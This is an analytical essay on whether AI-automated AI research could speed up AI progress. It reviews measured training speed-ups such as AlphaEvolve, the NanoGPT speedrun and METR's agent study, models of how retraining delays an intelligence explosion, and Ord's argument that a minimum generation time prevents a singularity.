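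A direct test would start with one pretrained model and give AI agents a year to improve it by any method except training from scratch. Every few months, the developer would apply the latest methods to a newly pretrained model and compare the two models on unfamiliar research tasks. If the gap stayed small, the feedback loop could run for a long time between large pretraining runs. If the gap widened, that would mean the old model was limiting research progress, even if its scores were still rising.

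## What AI systems have done so far to speed up training

AI systems can shorten the wait for a successor model by making training faster. They have made some small training runs dozens of times faster, but the clearest measured gain for a frontier model is about 1%.

### AlphaEvolve and Gemini's training time

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to improve programs. The models propose changes to the code, an automatic test scores each new version, and the system selects versions to modify and combine in the next round. It suits problems where a program can check the answer.

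Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to improve a kernel, a short program that performs one operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices by dividing them into smaller blocks, and AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide them. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the kernel became 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. On a 90-day run, that would save about 22 hours. *Google's AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math* reports that the gain was over rules designed by experts.

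AlphaEvolve also sped up a version of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for transformers, by up to 32.5%. Google Cloud says that better scheduling of data-centre jobs recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. Google DeepMind writes that optimising a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work, and this may help researchers more than the 1% does. All these figures come from Google.

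Meta reports much larger gains from a similar system, but against an easier baseline. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that its kernels for the models that choose advertisements run 1.2 to 17 times faster than versions written in PyTorch, a general-purpose library for neural networks. The paper claims only "competitive performance" against kernels that experts wrote by hand. It also claims that development now takes hours instead of weeks. In *FastKernels* (2026), where agents competed with expert kernels from production software, some agents also typically spent 6 to 12 hours on each operation.

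### Why a faster component may barely shorten the run

A faster component saves time only on its own share of the work. If it takes a fraction *p* of the run and becomes *s* times faster, then

new run time = old run time × (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

If a component takes 10% of the run time, making it infinitely fast saves only 10%. The table applies the formula to a 90-day run.

| Component's share of run time | Component's speed-up | New run time |
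|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.23 times | 89.2 days |
| 10% | 2 times | 85.5 days |
| 10% | Unlimited | 81 days |
| 50% | 2 times | 67.5 days |
| 50% | Unlimited | 45 days |
| 90% | 10 times | 17.1 days |

The first row is close to AlphaEvolve's result. If the kernel became 1.23 times as fast and total training time fell by 1%, the kernel must have taken about 5% of training time before the change. Even a kernel that took no time at all would have saved less than five days of a 90-day run.

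Some components also have little room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that runs at 50% efficiency, which can at most become twice as fast. If that kernel takes 10% of the training run, speeding it up can save at most 5% of the run. Methods that reduce the number of operations can improve more, and some have improved by orders of magnitude.

Each time AI speeds up the same part of a training run, it saves less time. Suppose a run has two parts that take 45 days each, and AI keeps doubling the speed of one of them. The first doubling saves 22.5 days, the second 11.25 and the third about 5.6, but the run never takes less than 45 days. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, which stalls unless AI starts to speed up the other part too. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making a model run faster, and less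 with designing new networks.

### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing correctness checks. Audience Intelligence's *The Research Loop*, which discusses Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026.

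Anthropic ran these tests on its own models. Cunningham and colleagues write that recent models generally beat humans who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem. Their evidence comes from the developers' own reports, in which the models still fail many complex debugging tasks.

A 52-fold gain is possible only if the original code is very inefficient. Frontier training code has less room for improvement because engineers have already optimized it. Beam's pretraining ran at 18% of its chips' peak speed, so perfect software doing the same arithmetic could have made its training steps at most 5.6 times faster.

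### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a better test of whether AI can improve code that people have already optimised. In this public contest, people train a language model with 124 million weights to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Record holders publish their code, and others build on it. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 77 records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up, according to an April analysis by METR (2026).

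People did nearly all of this work. The contest's history credits AI agents with four of the records, each alongside a human. One of the agents, Station, discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. METR judged all four contributions fairly shallow, unlike the Muon optimiser, which came out of the contest and is now used to train much larger models. But many recent human records were just as shallow. Nobody knows how much compute the agents used or how many of their attempts failed.

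The four AI records can account for only a small part of the speed-up. In a July follow-up, METR (2026) found that none of the records from about the 19th onwards contributed more than 8%. All four came after that, so together they account for at most a factor of 1.4 in the 31-fold speed-up. Human contestants may also have had uncredited help from AI, which this limit doesn't cover.

### The 700-fold speed-up since GPT-2

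Cunningham and colleagues write that better algorithms made training to GPT-2's loss about 700 times faster between 2019 and 2026. METR cites a nearly identical estimate by Parker Whitfill, which compares training times on the same hardware. If the speedrun contest accounts for a factor of 31, the remaining factor of about 23 came before it began, and so before agents set any of their records.

The total is uncertain, as METR also cites an estimate by Hans Gundlach that the cost fell only about 75-fold. Both analyses find that the number of operations needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or roughly 27- to 41-fold over seven years. The estimates therefore differ mostly in how much faster people made the same chips run. The larger estimate implies a factor of 17 to 26, and the smaller one a factor of 2 to 3.

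A third figure includes savings from cheaper hardware. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who matched GPT-2's test performance for about $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that hardware became roughly ten times cheaper per operation over about that period, which would leave a 60-fold gain from better methods and data.

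According to the same analysis, nearly all the progress within the speedrun came from using fewer operations. Running the same operations with faster software contributed only a factor of about 1.1, perhaps because the starting code was already efficient. The speedrun may therefore be a better guide to AI's ability to improve training methods than to its ability to write faster kernels. Some of the winning methods probably wouldn't carry over to larger models.

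### What agents add on their own

For its July study, METR had AI agents try to beat the speedrun record of March 2026. Each agent had up to five days, a budget of up to $10,000 and access to 32 H100 chips. METR then reran the agents' programs many times, because training times vary and some apparent gains are luck.

METR also estimated that a 1% speed-up takes human researchers about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record. It then calculated an "expenditure horizon" for each agent, the budget at which the agent and human researchers would make equal progress. With a smaller budget, the agent would make more progress.

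| Model | Confirmed speed-up | Expenditure horizon | Share of speed-up worth adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | $3,300 | About 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | $2,300 | About 50% |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | None | $0 | None |

At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would bring a speed-up of about 4%. The figures for human work are very uncertain. If a 1% gain costs people $10,000, Opus 4.8's horizon rises to $14,400, and if it costs $1,000, the horizon falls to $120. But the AI speed-ups don't depend on this assumption, and they are far smaller than what people achieved in the contest with an estimated $250,000 of work.

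The last column of the table comes from the contest's maintainer, who reviewed the changes. The maintainer especially liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some changes were too closely tailored to the contest, such as one that stopped updating part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target.

These results and Anthropic's 52-fold gain come from optimising the training of small models. The starting code probably explains much of the difference between them, since dozens of people had already improved the speedrun code and four earlier records had used AI agents. METR's agents may also have been less capable than the best available. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* points out that METR didn't test newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

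Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most of METR's agent runs. METR partly blames its own set-up, which gave the agents constant access to the chips. The two contestants each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on compute to set 25 records between them. One said the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute". If agents keep relying on many more experiments than people do, a compute shortage would hold them back more.

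### Other tests of automated training research

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* uses the contest to test whether agents can reproduce known improvements. In each of its 19 tasks, the agent receives the code for one record and tries to match the next. It may also get a hint, ranging from pseudocode (an outline of the program) to a description like one in a research paper. An agent that succeeds only with a hint has shown that it can implement an idea, but not that it could have found the idea itself.

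Karpathy's autoresearch project (2026) lets an agent look for new improvements to the training code of a small language model. The agent edits the code, tries each change in a short run and keeps the ones that help. METR lists the project as a case of AI speeding up training in Karpathy's nanochat project. PostTrainBench (2026) instead tests agents on post-training. METR suggests it could fill a gap left by the speedrun, which covers only pretraining.

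Agents can try many ideas on these tasks because each run is short. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the speedrun code in METR's study. Testing that many on a frontier model, one after another in 90-day runs, would take about 160 years. AlphaEvolve's 1% is the only measured gain so far that applies to the whole training time of a frontier model. The other gains show that AI can improve small runs, but not how much time it could save on a large one.

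### Reports of automation from AI companies

AI companies report much more automation than one might expect from these gains. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that AI did 26% of its R&D work in August 2026 with people supervising only at a high level, up from 1% in March. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Cunningham and colleagues. OpenAI says it uses AI agents to help train, evaluate and secure future models.

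Automating more of the work doesn't necessarily speed up progress by the same amount. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. The component formula helps explain how this fits with the 26% figure. If AI finished 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as AI writes more code.

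Surveys give higher estimates of AI's effect on productivity. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic staff using Claude Mythos Preview reported being about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and METR urges caution about self-reports like these.

Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold figure to test whether AI improvements alone are already enough to make AI progress accelerate. They calculate that, with compute and human labour held constant, this would require each extra point on Epoch's Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. A fourfold improvement over 16 points is about 9% per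 point, which is below the 15% threshold even if the self-reports are accurate.

The effect per point appears to be growing, so Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out reaching the threshold soon. Their calculation is very rough, and it assumes that better algorithms improve AI capabilities immediately, with no delay for training a new model.

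## How much retraining would slow an accelerating feedback loop

The standard model of the feedback loop also leaves out the delay from training, so it is a useful baseline for measuring how much that delay matters.

### When progress speeds up

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) explains the loop with a simple example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of AI software. The same chips can then run two AI researchers, who together write two papers a month. The pace of progress then depends on how many papers the next doubling takes.

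| Papers needed for successive doublings | Time for each doubling (months) | r |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 |

In every row, each doubling takes more papers than the last. In the first row, the research workforce grows faster than the number of papers needed, and an unlimited number of doublings would fit into eight months. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to slow progress eventually, but they are unsure how far software would improve before then.

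The last column gives the returns to research effort, or *r*, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Chan and colleagues derive it from this growth equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

This is a simpler form of Whitfill and Wu's equation that ignores compute. *A* is software quality, *E* is research effort, and λ again accounts for researchers hindering one another. β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. After full automation, AI does all the research, so Chan and colleagues make *E* proportional to *A*. The growth rate of software is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β). It rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, which means that

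*r* = λ/β > 1

Making *E* proportional to *A* is easy to justify when software needs less compute to run, because halving the compute per researcher allows twice as many researchers. It is harder to justify when better training produces a more capable model, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one brilliant one. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion, but call this assumption potentially questionable.

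The estimates of *r* come from Ho and Whitfill's 2025 essay, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their central estimates for three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1. They measured research effort by counting paper authors, so the results depend on which papers they assigned to each field. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from better data, which earlier work mostly left out, rather than from new algorithms. For a fixed stock of chips, Eth and Davidson put *r* at about 0.5 to 2 and the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%.

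### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use the averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes 76% as long as the one before.

They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, which is about how often software improvements now double the efficiency of training. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. Rounding up to nine gives a total of

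4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) = 17 months

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The assumed starting pace is conservative, because replacing a few thousand human researchers with millions of AI researchers would probably speed up progress straight away.

The equation leaves out training time. The table compares its doublings with a training run that always takes three months.

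| Doubling | Length | Months since full automation at its end | Doublings that fit into a three-month run at this pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 10.5 | 1.2 |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 14.0 | 2.0 |
| 7th | 26 days | 16.0 | 3.5 |
| 9th | 15 days | 17.2 | 6.0 |

From the third doubling on, a training run takes longer than each doubling of software. A model that finishes training in month 17 must have started in month 14, when software had doubled only five times. But in the equation, AI researchers in month 17 already benefit from all nine doublings, which makes them about 16 times as productive as that model.

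If training runs never get shorter, the nine doublings take about 40 months instead of 17, according to a rough calculation with the same parameters. The calculation assumes that a new run starts every three months with the best algorithms available, and that the finished model is as productive as those algorithms allow. Progress still accelerates, but by the end it is only about 2.4 times as fast as at the start.

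The 40-month estimate is too high if some improvements, such as better scaffolds, don't require training a new model.

### Using some of the gains to shorten training

Developers could also use a doubling of efficiency to halve the length of a training run instead of training a better model. In a March 2025 Forethought note on retraining, Tom Davidson reduces this choice to a simple rule.

Without retraining, software has to double *N* times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining raises this to *N* + 1, because the developer needs one more doubling to halve the length of training. Forethought's median estimate of *N* is about 5, so retraining raises the number of doublings to about 6. In an extreme case where *N* is 1, the number rises to 2.

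In Chan and colleagues' calculation, *N* is 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The table uses Forethought's rule, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months, to show how long progress takes to become ten times as fast.

| *N* | Without retraining | With retraining | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 months | 37 months | 19% |
| 2.6 | 17 months | 23 months | 34% |
| 1 | 8 months | 14 months | 71% |

Retraining causes the largest proportional delay where progress would otherwise accelerate fastest. It never stops the acceleration, because *N* + 1 is finite whenever *N* is. But this holds only if training runs can keep getting shorter without limit. By the time progress is ten times as fast, a run that originally took 90 days has to take nine. Ord expects super-exponential progress to end when generation time can't fall any further.

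Eth and Davidson make the same argument using the length of the runs. If each run takes a fraction *k* of the time of the one before, all future runs together take

length of first run / (1 − *k*)

If the first training run lasts two months and each later run takes *k* times as long as the one before, the total training time for an endless series of runs is 20 months when *k* is 0.9 and eight months when *k* is 0.75. A developer could use a 30-fold gain in training efficiency, for example, to make runs three times shorter and still train models with ten times the effective compute. Gains used to shorten runs can't also be used to increase effective compute, so if too much goes into shorter runs, the models may not improve fast enough for progress to keep accelerating.

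### Starting from a 100-day run

Forethought also modelled the delay in a spreadsheet and found a much larger effect. The spreadsheet starts when a developer has just finished a 100-day training run, using 10²⁹ FLOP, that produced the first AI able to do all AI research. The developer then uses half of the chips from that run to look for better algorithms and the other half to keep training the model.

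As algorithms improve, each operation adds more effective training compute, reaching four times the starting amount after 60 days. But the model's total effective compute has grown by only 60%, because most of it still comes from the original 100 days of training. The AI's productivity depends on this total, so it rises much more slowly than the algorithms improve. In a second spreadsheet without retraining, better algorithms raise productivity immediately.

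The table shows how long each version takes to reach infinite software quality. Infinite quality is impossible in reality, but these times allow a comparison between the versions.

| *N* | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 30 days | With retraining, first run 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 3 months | Not given | 10 months |
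| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the process take about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and two to two and a half times as long if it lasts 30 days. Progress also starts faster in the last row, where the first software doubling would take half a month with a fixed amount of AI labour, compared with 1.1 to 1.4 months in the other rows. Forethought concludes that a software intelligence explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months of full automation if training still takes three months at that point, unless gains that need no retraining are large.

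Some figures in the note's text conflict with its table of results. In the text, effective training compute and AI productivity rise 100-fold by day 200, but the table lists 1.3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, a 13-fold rise. By day 100, the rise is more than threefold in the text and 2.5-fold in the table.

The table is probably right, at least for the early period. Half the chips perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations a day. If their efficiency rises steadily from 1 to 4 over 60 days, they add about 0.65 × 10²⁹ effective FLOP, which is within a factor of 2.5 of the table's total of 1.6 × 10²⁹. The text may have confused the total with algorithmic efficiency, which would be about 100 times higher by day 200 if it doubled every month.

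It is also unclear how much of the delay comes from waiting for retraining to finish. Forethought writes that research gets all the chips in the version without retraining and half in the version with it, but also that software would initially double in 35 days in both versions if AI labour stayed fixed. If research does get half as many chips with retraining, part of the slowdown comes from having less compute for research.

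### Why the two methods disagree

For *N* = 3, Forethought's rule implies that retraining makes the process about 30% longer, while the spreadsheets imply that it makes the process take two or three times as long. The estimates differ mainly because the spreadsheets start with longer training runs. Their first run takes 30 or 100 days, even though software progress is already about ten times as fast as it was in early 2025. Under the rule, developers would have shortened their runs as progress sped up, and a three-month run would already be down to about nine days.

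The rule therefore suits gradual automation, and the 100-day spreadsheet a sudden jump to full automation. There has been little chance to see which is more realistic. Leading training runs stayed near three months long from 2023 to early 2025, and as late as September 2026 Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI.

With software progress ten times as fast as today, the formula for the longest run worth starting gives a length of about 32 days. Developers who followed it would be close to the spreadsheet case with a 30-day first run, in which retraining roughly doubles the time. A doubling is a more plausible estimate than either 30% or a factor of three, though it still depends on several generous assumptions.

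### The assumptions about training

One assumption is that developers can turn more efficient algorithms into shorter training runs. An algorithm that needs half as many steps can halve the length of a run. One that needs the same number of steps but half the arithmetic in each will do so only if each step also finishes in half the time, and communication between chips may prevent that. Forethought warns that retraining could slow an intelligence explosion much more if developers can't divide up the work well enough.

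The spreadsheet's first run may already be close to this limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that the shortest efficient run with 10²⁹ FLOP takes about 200 days on Nvidia H100 chips, or about 28 days with much faster connections. Those estimates could be wrong by a factor of three to ten, but they suggest that a 30-day run of this size needs hardware well beyond the H100.

Forethought's rule also treats research and training as consecutive steps, although developers do both at once. If each takes 30 days, doing them in turn produces a model every 60 days, while overlapping them could produce one every 30. The spreadsheet already overlaps research and training, so this assumption can't explain its longer delay.

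The spreadsheet's most favourable assumption is that the developer can switch to a better algorithm at any time and keep everything the model has already learned. This is realistic for some changes, such as better data or a better optimiser, but a different network design may not be able to use the old weights. Even when the developer can keep the old weights, they may hold the model back, as they may have done with OpenAI Five.

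Training a new model from scratch would add a long delay in the spreadsheet. The AI reaches 2.5 × 10²⁹ effective FLOP on day 100. If the developer instead starts a new model on day 60, with half the chips and algorithms four times as efficient as the original ones, it adds 2 × 10²⁷ effective FLOP a day and reaches the same total 125 days later, on day 185. With all the chips, the new model would get there on about day 122, but research would stop during training. Forethought doesn't report any results from Ege Erdil's version of the spreadsheet, which assumes training from scratch.

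The spreadsheet also assumes that a model with twice the effective training compute is twice as productive, which may be too pessimistic. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a later report from Forethought, estimates that using a doubling of training efficiency to make a model more capable is worth as much as two doublings in the number of AI researchers. If so, each improvement in the model would speed up research more than the spreadsheet allows. But the evidence is thin. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5.

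### Later estimates

The same report, from August 2025, simulates progress after full automation many times with different parameters. Software progress immediately becomes between 2 and 32 times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. The returns to research effort range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and fall towards zero as software approaches a physical limit.

Forethought replaces *N* with *N* + 1 in a variant with retraining. The table gives the chance that several years' worth of AI progress at recent rates would happen in a shorter period.

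| Outcome | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress in one year | 56% | 57% |
| At least 10 years of progress in one year | 17% | 19% |
| At least 3 years of progress in four months | 41% | 41% |
| At least 10 years of progress in four months | 12% | 14% |

Retraining doesn't reduce any of these chances, and it raises some slightly. Part of the increase is probably random, since the report's main results and the middle column both exclude retraining but still differ by up to a percentage point. The variant also lets developers use longer runs again once progress slows, which makes the slowdown more gradual.

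The variant is a weak test of the objection from training because it doesn't specify how long a run takes. Forethought assumes that software recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up means doubling every 11 days. A three-month run would span eight of those doublings. Forethought says its estimate of the initial speed-up already accounts for training time. But that estimate comes mainly from surveys of researchers, judgements about how they would use extra AI labour, and a simple formula for labour and compute. None of these includes a calculation of how long a run would take.

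The rule also adds little in most simulations. With the median parameters, software has to double 20 times before the pace doubles, so one more doubling adds only 5%. Most simulations in which progress accelerates very quickly would have a lower *N*, so retraining would slow them more.

Chan and colleagues (2026), who include Davidson, don't adopt any of these estimates and still find direct evidence lacking. They suggest that governments consider requiring AI companies to report how much training runs and experiments slow their progress. To test Forethought's rule, those reports would need to show whether training runs get shorter as research speeds up, and how much of each model's improvement required training new weights.

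## What a minimum generation time rules out

Forethought's rule for retraining works only if training runs can get shorter without limit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord works out what happens if they can't.

### Compounding continuously or once per generation

In Chan and colleagues' growth equation, every improvement immediately speeds up research, and the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that, with Chan and colleagues' parameters and a first doubling of 4.5 months, software quality becomes infinite 19 months after full automation. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Chan and colleagues treat it as the point where their model breaks down, and Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite.

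When AI improves by training successors, each gain starts to help only when the next model is finished. Ord therefore uses an equation that moves in steps:

*A*(*n*+1) = *A*(*n*) + *f*(*A*(*n*))

*A*(*n*) is capability after *n* generations, and *f* gives the amount that a system of that capability adds to its successor.

Whether growth happens in steps or continuously can determine whether a quantity becomes infinite in a finite time. With ordinary compound interest, the difference is modest: at 100% interest, $1 becomes $2 after a year with annual compounding and $2.72 with continuous compounding. But if a quantity *A* starts at 1 and grows at a rate of *A*² per year, it becomes infinite after exactly one year with continuous compounding. With annual compounding, it rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 over four years, which is faster than any exponential but finite on every date.

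Continuous models require a very particular formula, such as a growth rate of *A* log *A*, to produce growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. The stepped model produces such growth whenever *f* grows more than in proportion to *A*.

### The two conditions for infinite growth

The stepped equation counts generations and not months. To connect it to the calendar, Ord adds up the generation times:

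*t*(*n*) = *T*(1) + *T*(2) + … + *T*(*n*)

*T*(*i*) is the length of the *i*th generation, and *t*(*n*) is the date on which the *n*th one finishes. He then proves that capability becomes infinite in a finite time if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains add up to infinity.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is finite on that date. If the gains add up to a finite total, capability never rises above the starting level plus that total, even after infinitely many generations. If the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many generations finish by a certain date, and together they take capability past every finite level.

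Generation times that shrink towards zero meet the first condition only if they shrink fast enough. The table compares two patterns of generation times, in years.

| Generations completed | Total time if *T*(*n*) = 1/*n* | Total time if *T*(*n*) = 1/2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | Just under 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | Just under 1 |

In the middle column, the total time grows slowly but without limit. The third and fourth generations together take at least half a year, as do the next four, the next eight and so on. In the last column, infinitely many generations fit into one year. Eth and Davidson's series of training runs, each a fixed fraction of the length of the one before, has a finite total length for the same reason.

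A large gain per generation can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. Ord gives the example of a loop with generation time *T*(*n*) = 1/*n* in which each generation multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current level. Capability grows extremely fast but never becomes infinite. In a second loop, *T*(*n*) is 1/*n*^1.01, which shrinks only slightly faster, and the *n*th generation adds just 1/*n* to capability. Capability becomes infinite in this loop after about 100 years if the first generation takes one year.

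A minimum generation time makes the first condition impossible to meet. If each generation takes at least a month, at most 12 can finish in a year, and 12 finite gains add up to a finite gain. Because Ord expects such a minimum, he considers a singularity much harder to reach than in the continuous models.

Overlapping the training runs doesn't change this result, even if a developer finishes a new model every week. Ord models this case with an equation in which the speed of progress depends on capability a fixed time earlier. During any period shorter than that delay, research depends only on systems that existed when the period began, so capability can rise by only a finite amount.

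### Why a falling doubling time isn't enough

Forecasters often summarise AI progress with a doubling time, which combines the length of a generation with the size of its gain:

doubling time = generation time / log₂(growth factor)

A model that takes three months to train and doubles capability has a doubling time of three months. If it quadruples capability, the doubling time is 1.5 months, even though training still takes three months.

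Suppose every generation takes three months, and successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time falls from 3 months to 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, and it keeps halving if the pattern continues. But a year still contains only four generations, so capability rises by a finite factor of 32,768 in that year.

Rising growth rates don't imply a singularity either. Ord considers a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and 30% in the third. If this pattern continued, the measure would be about 310 times its starting value after a year and would never become infinite.

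### A worked example

Suppose each generation multiplies capability by 3, and the generation time halves from 6 months to 3, then 1.5, and so on. If it could keep halving, infinitely many generations would finish within 12 months. Now suppose that no generation can take less than one month:

| Generation | Length (months) | Month it finishes | Capability (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 | 6 | 3 |
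| 2nd | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 3rd | 1.5 | 10.5 | 27 |
| 4th | 1 | 11.5 | 81 |
| 16th | 1 | 23.5 | About 43 million |

By month 12, when capability would otherwise have become infinite, the developer has finished four generations and capability is 81 times its starting level. The minimum generation time removes the singularity, but capability still grows more than 500,000-fold in the second year, to about 43 million times its starting level.

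The height of the floor makes an enormous difference:

| Shortest possible generation | Generations by month 24 | Capability (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7 | 2,187 |
| 1 month | 16 | 43 million |
| Half a month | 29 | 69 trillion |

These floors are only illustrations, and Ord doesn't estimate the real one. It must be longer than the shortest possible training run, because a generation also includes some experiments and tests.

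### Growth once generations stop getting shorter

Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through several phases. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate than in the first phase. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

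The exponential phase depends on Ord's assumption that each generation multiplies capability by the same factor. Other assumptions lead to different growth at the floor:

| Gain per generation | Growth at the minimum generation time |
|---|---|
| A fixed amount | Linear |
| A fixed percentage | Exponential |
| A percentage that rises without limit | Faster than exponential, but never infinite |
| Gains that shrink and add up to a finite total | Levels off |

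Ord finds the fixed percentage quite plausible but gives no evidence for it. Chan and colleagues' equation implies a rising percentage if *r* is above 1. When research effort comes from the AI systems that existed *D* months ago, the equation becomes

d*A*/d*t* = *A*(*t*)^(1−β) × *A*(*t* − *D*)^λ

Li and colleagues prove that a fixed delay prevents a singularity in a model of this kind, but the logarithm of *A* still eventually grows by a factor of *r* during each delay. With Chan and colleagues' *r* of 1.39 and a delay of three months, the total number of doublings would eventually grow by 39% every three months, so each generation would bring more doublings than the one before. Software may reach its ceiling before this long-run pattern appears.

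A separate model leads to the same limit. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks whether an extra improvement in one development cycle leads to a larger or smaller extra improvement in the next. The answer depends on a ratio:

*R* = strength of the feedback / rate at which further progress gets harder

The strength of the feedback, *R*, includes only gains that survive testing and make it into a successor. If *R* is above 1, extra improvements grow from cycle to cycle. More chips or researchers can speed up this growth at first. Once research is very fast, the delay limits the growth of an extra improvement to a factor of *R* per cycle, even if research gets faster still. In Chan and colleagues' equation, *R* equals *r*, so Burtsev's limit matches Li and colleagues' result.

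*R* can also fall as progress gets harder. Burtsev shows that if research opportunities run out as capability nears a limit, *R* eventually drops below 1 and the feedback stops amplifying improvements. This fits Ord's final phase. A scientific breakthrough could still raise the limit and restart the acceleration.

Capability might reach the ceiling soon after the exponential phase begins. Ord lists several possible causes of a ceiling, including the limits of neural networks, the limits of silicon chips and a lack of training data for some skills. In the worked example, a ceiling at 1,000 times the starting capability would stop growth during the seventh generation, less than four months after the generation time reached its minimum.

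In an interview summarised by 80,000 Hours (2026) in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord says that AI improving AI probably won't cause an explosion, though he still finds the possibility credible. Current systems are good at coding, but he says they haven't shown that they can choose the most important experiments or invent new architectures. Even if AI could replace every human research skill, rising complexity might make progress flatten out. In the stepped equation, each generation would then bring a smaller gain, so shortening the generations would not be enough to cause an explosion.

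### Fast and slow loops running together

Developers run several feedback loops at once, from scaffold edits to new chip designs. In principle, the fastest loop could avoid most of the delay from training.

Ord doubts this because the fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so their gains would probably run out quickly, failing the theorem's second condition. Training successors can keep producing gains for much longer, but it fails the first condition because each generation takes months.

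The loops can still strengthen each other. Suppose each generation triples capability, and within a few weeks the developer finds a better scaffold that can make any new model twice as capable. If the developer has to find the gain again for every new model, capability is at most twice what it would be without the scaffold, and the growth per generation stays the same. If the gain carries over and each new model allows another doubling, each generation multiplies capability by 6 instead of 3. Four generations then increase capability 1,296-fold instead of 81-fold, with no change in generation time.

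Fast loops can also shorten slow ones, for example when better agents finish the experiments for the next model sooner. A slow loop can lower the floor on a faster loop's generation time, since new chips with quicker connections allow shorter training runs. In the table of floors, cutting the minimum from one month to half a month makes capability at month 24 about 1.6 million times higher. But a new chip design takes many months to reach data centres, so the floor would fall in occasional steps. The chip loop also has a minimum generation time.

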